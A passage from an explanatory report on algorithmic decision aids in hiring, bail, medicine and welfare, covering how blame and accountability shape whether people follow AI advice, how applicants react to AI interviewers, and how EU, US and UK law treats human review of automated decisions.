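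Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. In her model, a judge who releases someone without money bail risks public anger if that person commits a crime. A judge who demands money risks jailing someone who can't pay, which also does harm, but nobody can tell whether that person would have behaved well if released.

Here is the model with invented numbers. Suppose half of all defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and each one who does causes the judge 2 units of trouble. Demanding money then causes her an average of 1 unit of trouble. If a lenient decision that goes wrong causes her 10 units, she will demand money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, and this halves the trouble to 5 units, the threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent chance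 of misconduct now goes home without paying, although the judge's opinion of him hasn't changed.

The effect of the recommendation is well supported, but the judges' motive is less certain because Albright infers it from the model. The judges may have taken the law as a sign of how much risk the state would accept, or just found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. In her summary for the Minneapolis Fed, where she works, Albright is more cautious and mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

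She does have anecdotes that fit the blame explanation. Some New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

This protection did not necessarily make the judges' decisions worse, because fear of blame had probably made them too harsh before. The public sees the crimes of people whom judges release, but not the good behaviour that jailed people would have shown. Only 32 percent of cases had ended in release without money bail, while the new recommendation covered 90 percent. The state chose the cut-off that produced the 90 percent figure, and could have set a much stricter one with the same checklist. A recommendation protects decision-makers from blame when they make the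 decision its designer favours, so the benefit depends on whether the designer has chosen well.

### How jurors judge doctors

Researchers have measured blame more directly by asking members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor uses the hospital's AI to help choose the dose of a drug. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

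*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans in 2023, and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, not juries. The table rearranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received, so each pair of columns shows how much the AI's agreement helped the doctor.

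| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, people rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, even though the harm was the same. This was true for both the standard and the unusual dose. People rated a doctor slightly lower for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice than for giving the unusual dose on its advice. That doesn't support legal scholars' worry that doctors would reject unusual AI advice to stay out of trouble.

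The American pattern held in 2023, and Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a sign that attitudes there have been stable. But the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points that year, about a third as much as in 2020. Two of the German differences, for the public with the unusual dose and for doctors with the standard dose, could be due to chance. Following an AI still seems to offer some protection, but how much may depend on the country and the year.

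Radiology gives a stronger result. In a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a serious abnormality and was being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed:

| What the AI found | Sided with the patient |
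|---|---|
| No AI in the story | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

An AI that found the bleed therefore hurt the radiologist's defence much more than an AI that missed the bleed helped it. Bernstein thinks this may be because people assume AI is always right, which would explain why they condemn a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the third row less well, since someone who learns that the AI makes mistakes should find its miss a poorer excuse. Perhaps jurors inferred from the error rate that such misses were rare, which would make it reasonable to trust an all-clear.

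A radiologist may see an AI flag on a scan that looks normal to him. If he dismisses it and is wrong, he may face a jury. If he orders another test and the flag was false, the patient loses an afternoon and is unlikely to sue, so ordering the test is safer for him. Some of this caution is good medicine, because a missed bleed does far more harm than a needless test, but fear of a lawsuit leads him to order more tests than are good for the patient. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe and that patients suffer for it through follow-up tests and anxiety.

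The same team found in 2026 that people judge a radiologist less harshly when there is evidence that he checked. They asked 282 people about the missed bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 percent when he had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In the second version he both looked twice and formed his own view first, so the experiment can't show which of these changed people's judgement. The outcome was the same in both versions, so people were responding to how he had decided.

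All these participants read a short description alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. Hiring also differs from medicine, because a recruiter who misses a good applicant does no visible harm.

The pattern may not extend to public officials either. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran survey experiments in the United States about judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. They found no general tendency for respondents to blame a judge less for following the algorithm or more for departing from it. If judges believe that a recommendation protects them, as Albright suggests, they could still act on that belief even if they are wrong about how the public would react.

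### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people take the blame for a system they could hardly influence. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares their position to a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

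One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators believed a valve had closed, because an indicator light had gone out. But the light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, and the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

The idea fits a recruiter who has to approve 300 rejections a day, sees only scores, and gets a warning from her manager if she disagrees with the tool too often. If the tool turns out to have screened out older applicants, her employer can point to her name on every decision, even though she had neither the time nor the information to use her formal discretion.

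The idea that people are blamed for machines they couldn't influence doesn't fit the recruiter with the applicant who scored 41. She has met him, knows about the dropped connection and can set the score aside, so she deserves some of the blame if she rejects him without a second thought. The idea also doesn't fit well with the recruiter in Surati and colleagues' interviews who "almost blindly" passed along the candidates her AI agent had approved, as long as she could have read their files and chose not to. The radiologist in the jury studies had full control over his reading of the scan. A jury that blames him for ignoring a correct warning may be too harsh, but it is blaming him for a decision he controlled.

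Whether accountability helps depends on what the person could have found out and changed before the decision. Someone who can do neither has no way to act differently, so no kind of accountability can improve her decision.

### Whose questions, and about what

Even a recruiter with time and information may use them to serve the people she answers to. For example, the professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, the interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override an AI.

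These are a few people's accounts of themselves, but they match Lerner and Tetlock's warning about audiences whose views are known. Recruiters' own sense of fairness is a weak safeguard when they know what their manager wants. If he wants the score obeyed, they will obey it. If he wants vacancies filled fast, more accountability to him will make them faster, and they may let a biased recommendation through because questioning it would take time.

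Accountability is most likely to improve checking when the recruiter knows beforehand that she will have to explain how she reached her decision to someone whose preferred answer she can't guess. She must also have to explain the decisions in which she follows the aid. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, and in Allegheny County, child protection workers followed their tool slightly more when dropping a case needed a supervisor's approval. Rules like these make it easier to follow the advice than to override it, whether or not the advice is good. That is useful if most overrides are mistakes, but it gives nobody a reason to look for the aid's errors.

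People decide most defensively when they are blamed only for bad results, especially in hiring, where some bad results never come to light. A manager who questions a recruiter about every failed override but never about a rejection discourages her from taking a chance on an applicant who scored only 41. If he instead asks about a random sample of her decisions before anyone knows how they turned out, she has to be able to explain why she followed the score as well as why she overrode it.

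## When do applicants and the public accept automated decisions?

Job applicants can affect an employer by refusing to take a test, giving up halfway through, turning down an offer or complaining about a rejection. In surveys, most people object to software that decides who gets a job. Yet in a field experiment with about 70,000 applications, most applicants who had the choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one. People still made the hiring decisions in that experiment, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

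### What people say in surveys

In Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), about half of Americans thought AI would treat all applicants more consistently than humans would, but the most common view was that it would be worse at seeing the potential of some workers. Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023) reports that more than 70 percent of the roughly 11,000 adults surveyed opposed letting AI make the final decision. About two-thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to make hiring decisions. Many people therefore seem to think AI would be more consistent but still not want it to judge them.

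More recent surveys cover AI in general, at work or in public services. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) draws on interviews with about 26,400 people across the EU in April and May 2024, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) draws on a survey of 3,513 people in the UK that the institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024.

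| Where | What the question was about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US | The increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
| EU | Robots and AI at work | 62% positive |
| EU | Rules that ban fully automated decisions at work | 74% in favour |
| UK | AI systems making decisions that affect one's life | 63% uncomfortable |
| UK | AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% see a benefit, 59% are concerned |

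Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Most Europeans can welcome AI at work and also want to ban fully automated decisions, because the question about a ban describes a process with no human in it. Pew's question about final hiring decisions is similar. Neither question covers a recruiter who sees an algorithm's score and then makes her own decision, so neither result shows that most people object to decision aids.

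British views on AI in welfare are also less firm than the answers suggest, because only 18 percent of people had heard of this use. The share who were concerned rose from 44 percent in the 2022/23 survey to 59 percent in this one, although the two samples differ somewhat. Among Black respondents, 71 percent were concerned. The two most common worries, each chosen by 60 percent, were that officials would rely too much on the technology and that it would not account for individual differences. Worry about over-reliance does not always lead people to reject a system, since 64 percent had that worry about AI that looks for cancer in scans, but 86 percent still saw a benefit.

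Views may also depend on how much of the job the software does. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes workshops about Magic Notes, which writes transcripts and meeting summaries for social workers but doesn't decide who gets care. After discussing it, 74 percent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Without a figure from before the discussion, we can't tell whether the discussion changed people's minds.

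### When an AI conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

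The AI interviewer spoke with applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to work shifts, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

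| Share of all applicants who… | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

With AI interviews, offers rose by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and one-month retention by 17 percent. In a survey after the experiment, 173 of the firm's recruiters forecast the results. Only 15 percent predicted more offers with the AI, 13 percent predicted better retention, and 61 percent thought the AI's interviews would be worse.

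Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that, among people who started the job, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to stay for a month. In the paper, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. Of those who did start, about 82 percent were still there a month later in both groups. The AI therefore led to more hires, who were about as likely as the others to stay for a month.

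This is still a good result for the AI. The recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they gave higher marks to applicants the AI had interviewed. This may be because the AI's interviews gave them more information. Half of those interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, partly because human recruiters more often cut an interview short when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. Excessive generosity seems a less likely explanation, because we would then expect the extra hires to drop out sooner. In a revision from September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hired workers were no less productive.

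Applicants did not seem to mind the AI much. They accepted 92 percent of offers after an AI interview and 94 percent after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, both groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6 percent after a human one. Only 14 percent of the people invited to the survey completed it, so the offer acceptance rates are better evidence than the survey answers.

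Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. It was available at any time, which matters to people applying to several recruitment firms at once, so some may have chosen it more for the earlier interview than because it was an AI. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because the AI phoned applicants who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants who were already talking to the AI could easily have agreed to continue with it.

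The experiment does not show how people would respond if the AI also made the decision. It also does not show how many people would avoid an employer known for AI interviews, since everyone in it had already applied. Applicants ended 5 percent of the AI interviews with transcripts because they did not want to talk to an AI. That is far below the two-thirds of Americans who told Pew they would not want to apply, but the questions, countries and jobs all differ. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, so a replication by researchers unconnected to the firm would be valuable.

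Giving applicants a choice can hurt weaker applicants. Those with lower test scores were more likely to pick the AI, so an employer could treat that choice as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on data from the same experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment if the employer uses their choice to judge them. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses. These results come from a model, and nobody has shown that the recruiters in the experiment held the choice against anyone.

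### Applicants who lost interest

In *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) ran an experiment on how people respond to automated matching before they apply for a job. They emailed 4,534 students at an American university to recommend a short-term job. One version said that an AI had matched the student to the job, another that the employer had, and a third gave no source. All three were true, because the employer had chosen keywords and software had searched for them in students' LinkedIn profiles.

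About 8 percent of students clicked on the link. Mentioning the AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average, while mentioning the employer made no difference. This could be algorithm aversion, but the students may also have reasonably guessed that software would contact more people than an employer would, leaving each with a smaller chance of getting the job. For example, if an employer personally picks 20 people for one job, each has a 5 percent chance on average, compared with 0.5 percent if software emails 200.

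Bana and Boudreau found a larger drop among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which they take as a sign of aversion among people less familiar with algorithms. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. Clicking on a link is also a much smaller decision than turning down a job.

Avery and colleagues, who had recruiters and an AI tool score the same interviews, also measured how many applicants dropped out. Of the applicants who only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested, 85 percent did so. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68 percent took part. Only 40 percent of those asked to record answers to set questions, without an interviewer, completed the interview.

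Among applicants invited to record their answers, some were told that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. Completion was about 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, which could be due to chance, though the true effect might be as large as 7 points. The gap between the live and recorded groups was 28 points, which is too large to be due to chance even though the live group had only 94 people. Applicants therefore seem to have objected much more to recording their answers than to having software assess them.

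The recorded interview may put off strong applicants as well as weak ones. Among people with a college degree, 41 percent completed the recorded interview, compared with 67 percent for the live interview. Women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. In a separate experiment, 606 people who imagined applying expected an employer using recorded interviews to invite more candidates, and they thought the process was less fair.

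The three experiments suggest that applicants care about how an employer uses AI and what that implies about their chances. The AI in the Philippines phoned applicants, answered them and told them that a human would decide. The email to students involved no conversation, and the recorded interview required effort from applicants but gave them nothing in return. These differences might explain why the reactions differed, but the experiments also took place in different countries and labour markets, and none compared a talking AI with a recorded interview.

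### What makes a decision seem fair

The recorded interview seemed unfair to people who had not yet received any decision, so they were judging the procedure itself. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) offer one explanation of what people dislike about algorithmic procedures in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. In four laboratory experiments and a larger one inside an organisation, people considered the same personnel decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They thought the algorithm reduced people to numbers and left out qualities and circumstances that don't fit into a score.

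This fits the British worry about individual differences, and the earlier meta-analysis's finding that people prefer a human where individual treatment seems necessary. It may also help explain why applicants accepted the AI interviewer. They could tell it about a gap in their employment, and a recruiter would later hear what they had said. The man whose internet connection dropped during his online test had no chance to explain. His complaint about being reduced to a number is specific, because his score of 41 doesn't show that the dropped connection lowered it.

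People also judge a procedure by what it gives them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against certain groups did. An employer that surveys only the people it hired will therefore overestimate how fair applicants think its process is. Favourable outcomes can't explain much of the goodwill in the Philippine experiment, though, because the AI interviewer raised offers by only about one per 100 applicants.

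In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people in the UK to compare systems for processing visa and parking permit applications. People tended to accept a system more when humans were more involved, but the researchers found little sign that this made up for poor accuracy or high cost.

Many people want to be able to challenge automated decisions. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72 percent chose laws and regulations, 65 percent chose a procedure for appealing against its decisions, and 61 percent chose information about how it had reached them. The institute also told respondents that AI can aim to be faster and more accurate than humans but may not always be able to give reasons. Only 8 percent said accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62 percent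 wanted an explanation every time.

Nobody in the survey had to say how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and most claimants probably wouldn't accept many more wrong refusals in return for a clear letter. But explanations can also help correct errors, because a person who knows the reason for a decision can point out a mistake in it. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. System A wrongly refuses 50 of them and gives no reasons, so nobody can appeal effectively. System B wrongly refuses 80 but explains each refusal. If 48 of those 80 appeal successfully, only 32 people go without their money and B is better, but if only 20 do, 60 go without and A is better.

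The value of an appeal therefore depends on how many wronged people can use it. In the UK survey, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills were the most uncomfortable with automated decisions. If they also find it harder to appeal, which seems likely, a written explanation will help them least.

### Is the distrust justified?

A Dutch welfare scandal shows that people have had good reason to be wary of automated decisions. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. Its risk model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Harsh rules were also to blame, because they let officials reclaim a family's entire benefit over a small error. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

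Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency every two weeks. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would flag $13,000 as income she had hidden while on benefits, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

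The scheme raised more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people, and a Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that it had been neither fair nor legal. It applied the same rule to everyone, and the rule would have been easy to explain. But the rule was wrong for anyone with an uneven income, and the agency left claimants to correct the error.

In hiring, the harm is harder to see. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications by 3 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, an algorithm compared their play with that of current staff and recommended 58 percent of applicants on average. A human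 was unlikely to read the other applications.

American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination, if the gap is also statistically significant. Over all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and about 11 percent of the jobs that the researchers could test failed for Black applicants. Just over a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those jobs.

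Averages across jobs can hide racial gaps in acceptance rates, because a gap in one job can cancel out an opposite gap in another. Suppose one job accepts 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.6. A second job accepts 55 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants. Together, the jobs accept 105 of 200 white applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95, which is close to equal. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists an audit that found the same problem at a public employment service. In about 497,000 records, overall equality masked differences by salary and age.

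The four-fifths rule is only a threshold for a closer look, and about 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race. The study also did not test whether the games predict job performance, so it can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done well in the job.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten jobs were rejected by every employer, more than expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

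Some of this could be accurate, because a person unsuited to one job is often unsuited to similar ones. The researchers contrast their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, in which rejections looked independent. But that comparison is weak because the experiment used invented applicants, whose abilities would not have varied as real people's do. The simulation is better evidence that rejected applicants were not simply unsuitable, since every applicant would have received a recommendation for at least one of the supplier's jobs.

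The supplier also stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. If the applicant with the dropped connection had been playing these games, one evening's bad results could have counted against him for most of a year at every employer that used the games, whereas separate tests would have let him start again each time.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, found the opposite fault in two other recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which gave different scores to identical CVs. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the group created ten identical vacancies for a technologist and sent a copy of the same CV to each. It then sent all ten copies to a single vacancy, and repeated the test for a legal officer. On Talenteria, the scores differed enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

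Both platforms also rated a generic CV written by ChatGPT higher than the human-written one, although the generic version did not name the candidate's employers or universities. The test covered two platforms and two kinds of job, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are. But it undermines the usual argument for using software, which is consistency. The half of Americans who expected AI to be more consistent would be wrong about a tool that scores the same CV differently on each attempt.

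### Trust and trustworthiness

A system's trustworthiness depends on how well it works and whether anyone corrects its mistakes. Surveys and satisfaction scores measure only whether people trust it. The recruiters in the Philippines trusted the AI interviewer too little, at least for these jobs. An employer that chose one of the platforms in Privacy International's test because software is consistent would be trusting the platform too much.

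Applicants are badly placed to tell whether an algorithm is fair. A Black applicant rejected by a pymetrics algorithm sees one rejection, which looks the same whether or not the algorithm treats Black applicants fairly. Bommasani and colleagues needed the records of thousands of applicants to find the racial gaps. A pleasant interviewer, a clear letter or a human signature can make people more comfortable with a decision without making it any better, so widespread acceptance is poor evidence that a system is fair.

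Applicants sometimes know that a particular decision is wrong. The man who scored 41 can't say how accurate the test is on average, but he knows that his connection failed halfway through. If the employer gives him a way to report this to someone who can set the score aside, the recruiter can use what he knows. She learned about the failure only because she happened to interview him. If the system had automatically rejected everyone below 50, he might have had no one to report the error to.

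## Does the legal demand for a human reviewer work?

If an employer in the European Union let software reject everyone who scored below 50, the man with the dropped connection could object. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let him ask for a human to step in, give his side and contest the result.

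The word "solely" suggests that an employer could avoid the rule by having a recruiter click "confirm" under each rejection and saying that a human had decided. Courts and lawmakers have therefore begun to ask what the human contributes. Whether a rule based on that contribution applies depends on how recruiters behave, which outsiders can rarely see.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) took this approach in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after a poor report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't have those details.

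The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that a "decision" can include a calculated probability, and that software alone had produced this one. The score also significantly affected the woman, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low. The judges warned that if scoring did not count as a decision, companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them, and she would be unable to get an explanation from either.

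The case was about credit, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as another example of an automated decision. The court's reasoning also seems to fit a supplier that sells test scores to employers. A score of 41 could then count as an automated decision at a firm whose recruiters reject nearly everyone below 50, but only as advice at a firm whose recruiters interview half of those applicants.

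The court did not define "strongly". Rejection in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear how a court would treat lower levels of agreement, such as in Dell'Acqua's study, where recruiters made the same decision as an 85 percent accurate AI 74 percent of the time. The agreement rate also overstates the AI's influence, because the recruiters would have reached many of the same decisions without it.

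The ruling gives employers that want to avoid Article 22 an incentive to favour more overrides, even bad ones. A recruiter who follows an accurate score in nearly every case may be making the best decisions she can, but following it that often makes the score count as an automated decision. In the court's defence, Article 22 gives people a way to get an explanation and to object, which they need even when the score is usually right.

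The EU is revising the GDPR, so the rules may change. The European Commission's original proposal would let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

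### What the AI Act expects of employers

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" tools, which include most tools that screen, rank or assess applicants. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

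Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias and leaves out algorithm aversion. They read this omission as a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as power doesn't shift to machines, and they warn that suppliers may respond by designing tools that encourage people to reject too much advice. The warning seems justified, since most of the American bail judges did harm by overriding their algorithm badly.

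An employer can't escape the Act just by having a human make the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidance, whether the Act applies depends on how much the tool actually influences employment decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* mentions exceptions for tools that do minor work, such as narrow procedural tasks or improving something a human has already finished.

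Laux and Ruschemeier object that suppliers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, and that a tool meant only to support people can still steer their decisions. The exception covers fewer hiring tools than they suggest, because the Act always treats a listed tool as high-risk if it profiles people, and most software that scores applicants does.

None of these high-risk duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date had not changed by late November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to count on another extension. A tool already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep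 using an old test in 2028 without any of these duties.

Employers that comply with the AI Act could still break the GDPR. A firm might train its recruiters, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, yet they might reject almost everyone with a low score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA ruling, this could count as an automated decision under the GDPR.

### Could anyone prove automation bias?

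Laux and Ruschemeier explain why a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that the recruiter simply accepted the score. A single decision rarely shows bias, because the recruiter might have rejected the applicant anyway. Researchers normally detect automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting a firm's hiring process for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the instructions recruiters received and the time they spent on each file.

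Time records would show that someone approved 300 rejections in ten minutes, but they can miss less obvious failures to check the AI's work. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using an AI that was 85 percent accurate accepted about half of its mistakes, although they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI.

A court may also have no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which an employer has ten male and ten female applicants, and invites four of the men and three of the women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which falls below the supplier's own 80 percent minimum for fairness. A recruiter may still reasonably judge the process fair, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context than on such statistics.

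Another problem is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties, although the employer controls workload, training and accountability, which all affect it. The supplier controls little more than the screen and the instructions, and may decide that a paragraph of warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the warnings have to work, since Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that employers should share the duty.

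Even awareness of automation bias may not help much. Skitka's students knew that their automated monitor was fallible but followed most of its wrong instructions, and a warning about discrimination made little difference to the European professionals. An employer could prove that its recruiters all understood the bias, yet they might still miss most of the tool's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research and perhaps include a checklist of known causes and remedies.

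### American and British rules

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have drawn the line between advice and decision in several places.

| Rule | When it covers a tool |
|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The score replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it |
| California, civil rights regulations | The tool makes an employment decision or helps a human make one |
| California, privacy regulations | The tool replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making |
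| Colorado, 2024 act | The tool is a "substantial factor" in the decision |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The decision involves no "meaningful human involvement" |

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must get an independent bias audit of each covered tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist" hiring decisions, but the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters give the score, the CV and the interview equal weight can conclude that the law does not apply.

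Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't easily check. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't cover them. Asking recruiters would not settle it either, because several of those Surati and colleagues interviewed said they were in charge while relying heavily on AI.

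California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, avoid this problem. They apply the state's ban on employment discrimination even to tools that only help a human decide, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a tool. The state's privacy regulations do depend on the human's role. The person must know how to interpret the tool's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such tools for important decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

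Another California law, from September 2026, concerns firing decisions made by AI alone. As with Article 22, someone has to decide how much a manager must do before the AI is no longer acting alone.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by tools that are a substantial factor in important decisions. In August 2025 the legislature tried to rewrite the act but could not agree on changes, so it postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording therefore may not reflect what Colorado employers must do now.

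In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley is suing a software supplier instead of an employer. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that its screening discriminated against him by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions, and SCHUFA had made a similar argument about the banks.

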